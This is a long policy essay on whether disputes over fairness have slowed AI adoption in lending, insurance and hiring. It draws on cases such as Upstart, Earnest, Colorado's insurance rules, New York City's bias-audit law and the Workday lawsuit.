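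Disputes over fairness have not kept software from making the final decision on loans, at least among online lenders. At the platform that Coots and colleagues audited, software approved and priced every loan with no human involvement.

Upstart is an unusual lender, though. It volunteered and paid for the tests, and machine learning is its whole business, so it could hardly have stopped using it. A bank with a satisfactory older model can wait for the law to become clearer without losing much. The Upstart case therefore shows that a lender can deploy AI while a dispute over values is unresolved, but not that every lender will.

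### Reasons for a refusal

American lenders must also give applicants reasons when they refuse them credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued guidance in 2022 on how this duty applies to complex algorithms, and in 2023 told lenders that the reasons must be accurate and specific, according to Consumer Federation of America and Consumer Reports' *Urgent Call for Regulatory Clarity* (2024). Few people object to giving reasons, but it is harder to decide how much predictive accuracy a lender should give up to make them clear.

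A traditional scorecard makes the reasons easy to find because it adds up points. If an applicant loses 40 points for missed payments and 25 for a short credit history, the lender lists those reasons in that order. A machine-learning model can combine inputs in ways that don't add up so neatly. Suppose a model predicts these chances of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%:

| | Established in job | New job |
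| --- | --- | --- |
| Low card balance | 4% | 5% |
| High card balance | 5% | 14% |

The lender refuses only the applicant with a new job and a high balance. If it considers the balance first, the balance adds 1 percentage point of risk and the new job adds 9. If it considers the job first, the figures swap. One widely used method averages the two orders and gives each input 5 points. But the applicant could reduce the risk to 5% by paying off the card, and can do nothing about the new job except wait. An accurate explanation of the model may therefore differ from one that helps the applicant, and people can disagree about which one the lender owes the applicant.

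With hundreds of inputs, these methods can produce different lists of reasons for the same refusal. A lender can avoid the problem by using fewer inputs or restricting how the model combines them, but this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study for the non-profit FinRegLab, Zhao and Cochran (2025) note that some lenders use far fewer inputs than others, for a variety of reasons. The duty to explain is probably one of them, but it is unclear how much of the difference it accounts for.

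Advice to refused applicants about what to change can also raise a fairness problem. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) points out that a model can approve two groups at equal rates while requiring refused applicants in one group to improve much more before they qualify. The usual fairness tests would miss this difference.

### The settlement in Massachusetts

Earnest Operations, a student loan company, had used AI models to make lending decisions since 2014, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). In July 2025 the company agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over alleged breaches of consumer protection and fair lending law.

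Massachusetts alleged that the student loan lender Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). One of the models used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Like Upstart's use of test scores, this judged people partly by their classmates. Americans raised the same objection most often when Pew asked them about parole scores.

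Several of the other complaints had little to do with machine learning. Earnest automatically refused some people because of their immigration status, which takes only a simple rule. Its staff could override the models without written policies, the National Law Review reports, and the company sent refusal notices with inaccurate reasons because of limits in its system's design. The state also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary human decisions, so the models may have copied people's inconsistencies.

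Earnest agreed to drop the college default rate and the immigration rule, test its lending for fairness every year and report to the state. It did not have to stop using AI. Other lenders could learn from the settlement that failing to test is dangerous, but not how small a gap between groups has to be, since the state's announcement set no threshold. Earnest had been using AI for about 11 years before it settled, so the enforcement came too late to delay its deployment.

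### Did fairness law hold back better models?

*Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2025) makes the strongest case that disputes over fairness have slowed AI in lending. It argues that regulators and courts have judged lenders almost entirely by gaps between groups in approvals and prices. A more accurate model can widen those gaps, so lenders may avoid it for fear of an investigation. A lender can also pass the test without making better lending decisions. The lender in the first section's example had to approve three more people to reach a ratio of 0.90, and it could pick them at random, whether or not they could repay.

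Caro and colleagues want regulators to also look at how accurately a model identifies good borrowers in each group, for example by comparing approval rates among people who would have repaid. Credit files tend to contain less information about minority applicants, so lenders overlook more of the good borrowers among them. Machine learning and new data could help lenders find some of these people, and a lender could then defend a better model by showing that the model had identified them.

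Caro and colleagues give a plausible reason for delay, but they do not estimate how many models lenders have held back. Their evidence that lenders hesitate is a set of concerns described in an earlier FinRegLab report. They also mention an arrangement that may have reduced the problem for one company. In 2020 the CFPB gave Upstart a no-action letter, a conditional assurance that the regulator did not intend to take action against it, and required it to test its model's accuracy for each group.

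Judging models by their accuracy wouldn't end the dispute over fairness. Coots and colleagues examined 79,251 loans that an American online lender made in 2019. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to men earned 8.3%, against 9.1% for women. The researchers rebuilt the lender's model without race or sex as inputs and found that it underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. By this measure, Black borrowers were getting favourable prices.

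Adding race and sex to the model corrected both errors. It would also have lowered approvals for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points, and it would have been illegal disparate treatment. Overall accuracy barely moved. The chance that the model would rank a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid went from 66.5% to 66.7%. The two models were about equally accurate and treated the groups differently, so accuracy can't decide between them. (The lender withheld its actual risk scores, and its data on race and sex were estimates that it had made from names and addresses, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

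Relman Colfax's test would support approving more Black applicants, while a test of equal pricing for equal risk would support approving fewer at this lender. Caro and colleagues' preferred measure, the share of good borrowers approved, could support either. A regulator who judged lenders by "accuracy" instead of approval gaps would still have to choose a measure of accuracy.

### The case for a duty to search

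Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that fairness law need not push lenders towards worse models. They reason that because many models are usually about equally accurate, there is almost always one with the same accuracy and a smaller gap between groups, although finding it takes deliberate effort.

Black and colleagues would require lenders, employers and landlords to make a reasonable search for alternatives before deploying a model that produces a gap between groups, and to adopt a suitable one if they find it. Usually the search is left to the person who complains, who has neither the data nor the model. Developers already compare many versions of a model to find the most accurate, so checking each for gaps costs little extra. In the Upstart case, the monitor took most of two years to find an alternative to the company's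 model, which Upstart had moved on from by then. Black and colleagues think Upstart would probably have found an alternative faster and more cheaply if it had been required to look.

This answers Caro and colleagues only where a fairer model is as accurate. Relman Colfax reported that fairer alternatives often score worse on accuracy, because developers have tuned the original model for it. The proposal also depends on how much loss of accuracy is allowed (the ε of the first section), which Upstart and its monitor disagreed about. A duty to search for alternatives would not by itself determine which ones lenders must accept. Black and colleagues also concede that a search may find only a small improvement, especially when the original model makes few errors.

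Both sides of the argument think that unclear rules have delayed machine learning. Consumer Federation of America and Consumer Reports told the CFPB in 2024 that many lenders were holding off because the rules were unclear. They had heard of banks where some staff wanted to search for fairer models but colleagues stopped them, apparently fearing that a search would create legal risk. The groups were lobbying for written guidance and offered anecdotes rather than counts. The CFPB instead removed disparate impact from its credit rules in 2026. American Banker reported that some experts expected precise rules to encourage lenders to game the measures.

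### How much better are the new models?

The larger the gains from machine learning, the more a delay matters and the more reason lenders have to hurry. Zhao and Cochran compared machine learning with logistic regression, the most common traditional method, on the same American credit data. They checked the predictions against what happened to accounts opened in 2018 and 2019.

| Credit bureau data only | Traditional model | Machine learning |
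| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of ranking a defaulter as riskier than a repayer | 86.5% | 88.3% |
| Applicants approved at a 3% risk limit | 65.2% | 67.7% |

The machine-learning model approved nearly 4% more people overall, but at least 9% fewer of those who went on to default. At 2023 volumes, 4% more approvals would mean about two million extra credit cards and 152,000 extra mortgages a year. Predictions improved for every racial group. For lenders that accept riskier borrowers, approvals rose less or fell, but the models screened out even more defaulters. The data included few people with little or no credit history, who might have gained the most from the study's other innovation, the use of bank-account data. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One funded the study.

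More accurate predictions for all borrowers can still widen the gap between groups. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* describes a 2022 study in which Andreas Fuster and colleagues applied machine learning to American mortgages. They found that it expanded credit overall but could increase the differences in interest rates between racial groups. According to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), the cause was mainly the model's greater flexibility in finding patterns, not inputs that acted as proxies for race. A lender therefore can't remove such a gap just by deleting those inputs.

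Companies that sell these models report much larger gains. Upstart says it approves 116% more Black applicants than a more traditional model would, at interest rates 36% lower. Zest AI says its software has raised approvals of Black applicants by 41% without adding risk. A lender that already approves 65 of every 100 applicants could raise approvals by at most 54%, so Upstart must be comparing itself with a much stricter lender or serving applicants whom most lenders refuse. Its figure may be right for those applicants but is a poor guide to what a large bank would gain.

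### Fraud detection and the cost of checking a model

If disputes over fairness were the main obstacle, banks should have adopted machine learning sooner for uses that few people contest. Fraud detection fits this pattern, since card companies began using neural networks to spot suspicious payments in the early 1990s. Researchers had tested neural networks on loan applications by 1996 and found modest but consistent gains, yet logistic regression remains the usual method for scoring loans.

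But fraud detection is also an easier problem.

| | Checking payments for fraud | Approving loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the bank learns the outcome | Often within weeks | After a year or more |
| What happens after a false alarm | The customer can confirm the payment | The applicant goes without the loan |
| What the bank learns from a refusal | Often whether it was right | Almost nothing |

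Relman Colfax ran into the last of these problems with Upstart, whose data covered only people who had received loans. If an older model wrongly refused a certain kind of applicant, the data used to train a new model won't show those people repaying. Fraud also changes constantly, so models that learn quickly are more useful there, while an old credit scorecard may work tolerably for years. These differences could explain much of the delay even if nobody argued about fairness.

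Critics may yet challenge the fairness of fraud checks. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* argues that firms should test these checks for disparate impact too, because flexible models may produce gaps between groups there, as they do in lending. If critics took up this concern and banks kept using the checks, that would be good evidence that a fairness dispute alone does not stop a useful tool.

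The cost of validating a model is another obstacle, especially for small lenders. Suppose a new model costs $500,000 to check and install, increases lending by 4%, and earns $300 on each extra loan. A lender that makes 5,000 loans a year would gain 200 loans and $60,000 a year, while one that makes five million would gain 200,000 loans and $60 million. Fewer defaults would add to both sums, but the small lender might still lose money for years, even under a rule that everyone considered fair. It could rent a model instead, as Verity Credit Union in Seattle does from Zest AI, but it would then depend on the supplier's tests.

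Large banks have the staff, data and volume to justify the expense, so their choices are better evidence of whether disputes over fairness slow adoption. Zhao and Cochran describe lenders that have adopted machine learning but still use only traditional credit data, because they worry about the compliance work of changing both at once. In the study's tests, adding bank-account data to the machine-learning model raised approvals by only another half a percentage point, so most of these lenders were postponing a small improvement. Some of that compliance work would remain even if everyone agreed about fairness, because a bank must also show that new data are reliable and that the model will still work when the economy changes.

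## Have disputes over fair pricing slowed AI in insurance?

Like lenders, insurers predict what customers will cost them, and critics object to some of the same data. But insurance also exists to spread losses among many people, so insurers and their critics have a more basic disagreement about how far people should pay for their own risk.

### Paying for your own risk, or sharing it

Actuarial fairness is the ideal that each person's premium should match their own expected claims plus a share of the insurer's costs. By this standard it is unfair to charge a careful driver for a reckless driver's crashes. Solidarity is the ideal that people should share some risks regardless of each person's expected claims, perhaps because nobody chose those risks or because everyone needs the cover. Most people hold some of both views. Few would object to a higher premium after a drunk-driving conviction,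 but many would object to one for an inherited disease.

The ideals conflict when something that predicts claims is also more common in one group. Suppose a score sorts 2,000 drivers into two classes. High scorers cost the insurer $400 a year each on average, and low scorers cost $800.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High scorers | 800 | 400 |
| Low scorers | 200 | 600 |
| Average premium with the score | $480 | $640 |
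| Average premium without it | $560 | $560 |

If insurers use the score, everyone pays what they are expected to cost, and group B pays a third more on average. Without it, the groups pay the same, but the 400 high scorers in group B pay $160 more than they cost. A better score would not close the gap between the groups, because their expected claims really do differ. It would also be hard for one insurer to drop the score alone, since a rival would offer the high scorers $400 and leave that insurer with the expensive customers.

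American car insurers have used a score like this, built from people's credit histories, since the 1990s. Heller and DeLong (2023), in *The One Hundred Percent Penalty*, a report for the Consumer Federation of America, compared quotes for the same 35-year-old with a clean driving record. The minimum legal cover cost $470 a year with excellent credit, $701 with fair credit and $1,012 with poor credit. In Colorado the quotes were $588, $786 and $1,028. Consumer Reports told Colorado's legislators that drivers there with a clean record and poor credit paid an average of $2,773, while drivers with a drunk-driving conviction and excellent credit paid $1,632 (Colorado General Assembly, *Typed Text of Testimony Submitted*, 2021).

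In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, reported that the scores predict claims, including within each racial group. Only a small part of their predictive power came from acting as a proxy for race. But 26% of African Americans had scores in the lowest tenth and 3% in the highest, according to insideARM's *Minorities Have Lower Credit Scores*, so African Americans as a group were likely to pay more. The FTC tried and failed to build a score that predicted claims as well with a smaller racial gap.

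The Consumer Federation of America (2007) quoted Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, who called it outrageous to describe credit-based insurance scores as good for consumers when they had a disparate impact on minorities. Wu and her allies also doubted the FTC's facts, suggesting that something else might explain the link between credit and claims. The dispute is partly factual, but it hasn't stopped insurers from using the scores. Heller and DeLong counted three states that ban them in car insurance (California, Hawaii and Massachusetts). Homeowners with low scores pay an average of $1,996 more a year than those with high scores, according to a report described in PropertyCasualty360's *States most impacted by credit-driven insurance pricing* (2025).

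### One set of figures, two conclusions

Washington, D.C.'s Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking collected data on car policies with one driver and one vehicle, and estimated each driver's race from their name and address. Its report, *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, includes this comparison for 2019 and 2020.

| | White drivers | Black drivers |
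| --- | --- | --- |
| Average premium | $710 | $1,024 |
| Average losses the insurer paid | $256 | $612 |
| Losses per dollar of premium | $0.36 | $0.60 |

Insurers were quick to say that the study confirmed their pricing was not unfairly discriminatory, Carrier Management (2024) reported. By the actuarial standard, Black drivers were getting the better deal. To bring them to the same 36 cents on the dollar, insurers would have to charge them about $1,700. (That overstates it, because part of each premium covers fixed costs that don't rise with claims.)

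The Department used a different standard, calling premiums racially equitable if the difference between groups was small enough after allowing for acceptable factors. A factor was acceptable if it had an explanation that an ordinary customer could follow, as a driving record does, or if nobody expected it to correlate strongly with race. Across all the policies, the gap in premiums was $326, or $271 after allowing for such factors. The Department did not specify how small the gap had to be, saying "No threshold for now".

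More facts might narrow the dispute a little. The Department suggests, for example, that wealthier drivers pay for small repairs themselves and park off the street. This would explain some of the difference in claims, but it wouldn't settle who should pay for that difference.

Other arguments about car premiums are about facts, and better data could settle them. In 2017 ProPublica and Consumer Reports found that some insurers charged minority neighbourhoods up to 30% more than other areas with similar accident costs. James Lynch of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, told Colorado's legislators that the researchers had mishandled postal areas with few claims. In Chicago, he said, insurers paid out 55 cents per dollar of premium in minority neighbourhoods and 53.8 cents elsewhere.

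### Colorado's law and its missing number

In June 2021 Colorado's House voted 41 to 23 to pass SB21-169, a bill on insurers' use of algorithms, predictive models and outside data such as credit scores. The governor signed it on 6 July. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), the insurance commissioner had to consult interested parties and then write rules for each type of insurance on how an insurer can show that it has tested for unfair discrimination.

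Kelly Campbell, speaking for the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, had already raised what the bill left open, telling the House committee that the definition of "unfair discrimination" was the heart of the legislation. The association wanted a definition consistent with pricing by risk, and an objective standard for how much difference between groups is too much. Campbell gave the example of an employer who hires 60% of one group and 50% of another, which passes the four-fifths rule.

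The commissioner's office, the Division of Insurance, began with life insurance. It held its first meeting in February 2022, according to its invitation, *You're Invited*, and started on car insurance in April 2023. It split the work into two rules. One covered governance (written policies, oversight by senior managers and regular reports), and the other would set the test.

| | Governance rule | Testing rule |
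| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft | February 2023 | September 2023 |
| In force for life insurers | November 2023 | Not adopted by June 2026 |
| In force for car and health insurers | October 2025 | Not adopted by June 2026 |

The governance rule also had opponents. Brian Bayerle of the American Council of Life Insurers said in *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance* (Morelli, 2023) that the draft appeared "unworkable" and would probably make it harder for insurers to innovate. The rule was in force about seven months later.

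The Division confirmed in its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) that it had not adopted a testing rule, and excused life insurers from describing their tests in the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025. It reissued the bulletin in June 2026, extending the waiver to car and health insurers until a rule exists, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. That was nearly five years after the governor signed the law. The Division's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to correct any unfair discrimination they detect through the Division's tests, though those tests do not exist yet.

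### What the draft test required

The Division's only published proposal for a test, its *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, applied to life insurance. It had four steps:

1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and address.
2. It compares approval rates between groups, allowing for age, gender, tobacco use, and the type and size of policy. It needs to go further only if a gap is statistically significant and at least five percentage points.
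3. It compares premiums per $1,000 of cover in the same way, and goes further if a group's premium is at least 5% above the average for all policies.
4. If it fails either comparison, it fits a statistical model twice, first without race and then with it. If adding race changes the weight on any piece of outside data, that data counts as unfairly discriminatory and the insurer must correct the problem.

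Campbell gave 60% against 50% as an example of an acceptable difference. That ten-point gap is twice the limit in step 2. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023), a professional association, sent the Division pages of technical comments on the draft but said it had no specific threshold to recommend.

Step 4 has no threshold. As the Academy pointed out, adding a variable to a regression often changes the weights on the others, because the model estimates them all together. If the weight on credit history fell from 0.200 to 0.198, the insurer would have to act. The FTC's study of car insurance found a small proxy effect, so the scores it examined would probably have failed a test like this, even though the FTC judged that they mostly measured risk.

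The Academy's other objections were more practical. Estimates of race vary with the method and the census data, and step 2 does not adjust for applicants' health, which is the main thing a life insurer asks about. In further comments in 2024, the Academy doubted that Colorado produces enough life insurance applications for statistically significant results. A small insurer could therefore stop at step 2 with the same gap in approvals that would send a large insurer on to step 4.

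These problems would have slowed the rule even if everyone had agreed about fairness, and insurers did offer a way round some of them. Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, lawyers who advise insurers, report in *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025) that the American Council of Life Insurers proposed its own version of the test in June 2024, which let companies choose how to estimate race. But the two sides also disagreed about what to test. The Academy agreed in September 2024 that life insurance premiums are generally a poor outcome to test, because so much besides the model affects them. It went further on car insurance in its *Feedback on the Template and Requested Data for the Colorado Data Call* (2025), writing that nobody can identify unfair discrimination by looking at premiums without losses. This is the actuarial ideal, though the Academy presented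 it as a point of method. The D.C. regulator, by contrast, looked first at premiums.

Consumer groups want more than accurate pricing. Heller and DeLong would ban credit information from car insurance pricing even if insurers can show that it predicts claims. They would then test whatever replaces it to make sure it does not recreate the gap.

The number is probably missing more because of values than because of statistics. The governance rule also met strong objections, but the Division finished it within a year. More than two and a half years after the first draft of the test, there was still no final version. This comparison is imperfect because a test is harder to write than a list of procedures, and the Division was working on car and health insurance at the same time.

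### Did insurers hold anything back?

Colorado's insurers had little reason to stop using the outside data and models they already had, because the governance rule allows them and the waiver exempts insurers from reporting test results. Whether insurers shelved new projects is unknown. The law requires the Division to report to legislators each year on any rate changes the law causes, but not on models that insurers abandoned. An insurer choosing a new model might well have waited, since a strict version of step 4 could have forced it to rebuild the model.

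National surveys give some indication of how an unsettled dispute affects AI adoption. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association, has surveyed insurers one line of insurance at a time.

| Line | Report published | Share of insurers | What the share counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | December 2022 | 88% | Use, plan to use or plan to explore AI |
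| Home | August 2023 | 70% | Use AI or have an interest in it |
| Life | December 2023 | 58% | Use AI or have an interest in it |
| Health | 2025 | 84% | Use AI, including simpler statistical models |

The car survey covered 193 insurers (Hilton, *NAIC survey*), and the life survey covered 161 (InsuranceNewsNet, *58% of life insurers use artificial intelligence or are interested*). The health figure comes from 93 companies in 16 states. It is not comparable with the car and home figures because regulators deliberately included generalized linear models in the health survey (NAIC, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, 2025). The car survey left out these traditional formulas, which car insurers use to set most prices, so it missed much of the contested pricing.

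Car insurers told regulators that they were staying away from controversial uses of AI, Hilton reports. Around seven in ten reported AI in claims handling, compared with about a quarter in setting prices and fewer than a fifth in underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms). This gap could reflect disputes over fairness, but an insurer that already has a good pricing formula, approved by its state regulator, also gains less from replacing it than from automating claims forms.

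Disputes over values are a poor explanation for how life insurers use AI. Colorado chose to regulate underwriting first, yet life insurers told the NAIC that they used AI mainly for marketing and underwriting. They used less AI overall than car and home insurers, for reasons that included limited resources and no compelling business need, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Fall 2023 National Meeting Highlights*. Life insurers also see few deaths among recent customers, so it takes many years to test a new model. British insurers similarly told the Bank of England that they had too little data to tailor some products with AI.

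Outside Colorado, regulators have also found it easier to agree on procedures than on numerical standards. The NAIC said when it published the health survey that nearly 30 states had adopted its bulletin on how existing insurance law applies to AI.

### Denied claims and the clinician's signature

When health insurers decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, the dispute is less about price than about who makes the decision. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of accepted tests, and the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. Cigna disputed the account, and patients sued.

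Later that year the families of two former UnitedHealth members sued the company, alleging that it had used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut short the care of elderly patients in nursing facilities. UnitedHealth said that the tool guides its staff and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let the breach of contract claims go ahead.

The families' complaint alleges that about 90% of appeals against these denials succeeded, though very few patients appealed. If ten people in every 1,000 appeal and nine of them win, the insurer may have been wrong about only those nine or about nearly all 1,000. Reviewing a random sample of denials would settle that factual question. People with different values could still disagree about whether software should be allowed to refuse care when its error rate is as low as a doctor's.

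Since January 2025, California has required a physician or another qualified professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws restricting AI denials in 2025. Colorado put a similar requirement in its amended governance rule. Alvarez and colleagues note that when a model informs a decision to refuse or change a request for authorization, a clinician acting for the insurer must be ultimately responsible.

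These laws limit what the software may decide, but insurers can still use it to approve requests, sort them and recommend refusals. Evidence of the laws' effect on patients is thin, and the Cigna case suggests that the effect could be small, because a doctor had signed those denials. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of a doctor's time, while at ten minutes each they would take 50,000 hours, or roughly 25 doctors working full time for a year. Requiring a clinician to decide will slow insurers down only if the requirement also makes the clinician read the file. Colorado's wording also covers only requests made before or during treatment, whereas the Cigna denials concerned bills for care that patients had already received.

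### Europe's ban on pricing by sex

A court settled one such dispute, over whether European insurers could price by sex. An EU law of 2004 required equal treatment of men and women in the sale of goods and services, but let member states exempt insurers whose statistics showed that sex affected risk. Young men have more serious crashes than young women, and women live longer. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats challenged the exemption, and on 1 March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. Without rejecting the statistics, the judges held that an exemption with no end date contradicted the law's aim of equal treatment.

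Insurers complied by charging men and women the same for new policies, other things being equal, and kept looking for other predictors of risk. The European Commission's guidance let them keep using factors that correlate with sex, such as a car's engine size, if they affect risk in their own right. Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, later found signs that British insurers were charging young drivers more if they worked in mostly male occupations. Insurers that may not ask about sex also have more reason to measure driving directly, with a device that records speed and braking. The D.C. regulator thinks such data could explain risk much more clearly than credit history does, but warns that it may correlate with race as well.

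The ruling was easy to apply because it banned an input, and anyone can check whether a formula uses a person's sex. Colorado's legislators could have banned credit history, as California has for car insurance. They instead chose a general standard that covers every kind of outside data, and insurers cannot test a model against it until the Division says how large a gap is unfair.

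## Why did AI hiring tools spread despite the dispute?

Employers have adopted AI hiring tools quickly despite the dispute over fair hiring, which makes hiring the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that disagreements about values slow the use of AI. American employers have had a numerical threshold for flagging possible discrimination since 1978, when federal guidelines set out the four-fifths rule of thumb, while Colorado's insurers are still waiting for one. The rule did not end the dispute, and the public still dislikes the use of AI in hiring. In Britain, 64% of people reject the use of AI to filter job applications, according to an August 2026 YouGov poll reported in TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI*.

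### How many employers use AI, and for what?

Estimates of the share of employers that use AI in hiring run from 27% to 87%. The lowest comes from SHRM, the main professional body for human resources (HR) staff in the United States. *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports the highest, which comes from a survey. Company size probably explains part of the gap, as it does in British finance. SHRM found 60% adoption among organisations with at least 5,000 staff. Several of the higher figures also come from firms that sell hiring software or help with résumés, and "using AI to hire" can mean asking a chatbot to write a job advert.

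The dispute over values has plainly not stopped employers from using AI to screen or rank applicants. Résumé Genius, a résumé-writing service, polled 1,000 American hiring managers for its 2026 report. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that 35% said their companies used AI to screen or rank applications, 33% to schedule interviews and 32% to find candidates. Nobody campaigns against automated scheduling, so if the dispute were the main obstacle, ranking should lag far behind scheduling, but it is about as common. Ranking might be more common still without the dispute, since it saves more work than scheduling.

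A person usually makes the final hiring choice, but software often screens applicants first. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65% of hiring managers surveyed said AI automatically rejects applicants before a person has reviewed them. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, software rejects 200, and a recruiter reads the rest and hires one. The employer can truthfully say that a person made the hiring decision, although software alone rejected half the applicants.

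Employers also have a pressing reason to automate, because they receive so many applications. HireVue (2026), which sells interviewing software, reports that 71% of candidates use AI to write résumés, and Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) links the resulting surge in applications to the spread of AI interviews. Unlike a bank whose scorecard works well enough, a recruiter with several hundred similar applications for each job has no acceptable older method to use instead.

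Among HR leaders who had not adopted AI, the most common reason was not knowing what it could do (67%), according to Rework (2026), a vendor summarizing SHRM's survey of 1,908 HR professionals. In states with laws on AI in employment, 57% of HR professionals were unaware of those laws, according to another summary of SHRM's findings by stateofai.pages.dev (2026). Managers who don't know about a law won't delay using AI because of it, though a large company's lawyers will usually know about it.

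### What New York City's law requires

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and after two postponements it took effect in July 2023.

The law covers an "automated employment decision tool", which means software that uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a score, ranking or classification, and that "substantially assists" or replaces a person's judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool meets the second condition only if the employer does one of three things:

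- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- lets the output overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's view

Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. The law applies to an employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between experience and education, but not to one that gives the score 33%, experience 34% and education 33%.

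An employer with a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. An impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. The rate is the share of people selected or, for tools that give scores, the share who score above the median.

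Comparing the shares of men and women who score above the median can be a poor guide to what happens to applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The published ratio is 0.48 / 0.52 = 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.03 / 0.07 = 0.43.

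Employers that use the same vendor's tool may also pool their data. If the tool advances 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women at one employer, and the reverse at another, the pooled ratio is 1.00, although the first employer's own ratio is 0.67. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) describes Stanford research that found a similar problem, in which a tool passes an audit overall but systematically screens out some groups.

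The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.50 complies by publishing that number. The council thus avoided deciding what result should count as passing, the question that has held up Colorado's test for insurers, and the law took effect within two years.

### Why so few employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for the required audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, the students and researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

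These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, or may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. Others may have sent the notice by email, put the audit on a page that is hard to find, or paid for an audit and kept it private. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

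One employer said that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. This was the only clear case among the replies of a law on bias narrowing the use of AI.

Of the 386 published impact ratios, only nine were below 0.80, the four-fifths threshold. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers with the worst results have the most reason to keep them private. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a poor ratio on a company's website could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case.

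For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every public audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116, published by employers, software vendors and auditors. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. Most audits showed no breach of the four-fifths rule. But many applicants had not stated their race or sex, and the researchers calculated that accounting for them could often put the tools in breach.

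The city did little to find out more. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, and few applicants know that software has screened them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the department's work up to June 2025. The department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

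If all 17 problems were real, the department caught about 6% of them when it read the documents. In the earlier investment example, a firm had a reason to wait for a clear rule only if the chance of enforcement was above 60%. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and seeing demonstrations of their tools, so the chance of enforcement may rise.

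### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer turned him down, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday supplies HR software to more than 11,500 organisations. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advert and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low.

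Workday denies discriminating and says that its customers decide whom to reject. Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that software takes part in a decision when it recommends some applicants and rejects others. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over 40 to join his age claim. At that stage he needed only plausible allegations, so the order was not a finding that the software discriminates.

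In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026). She held that a vendor can be directly liable for its part in screening, even if its customers are not. A disability claim that also survived alleges that hiring software can treat medical leave, for example, as a proxy for poor health.

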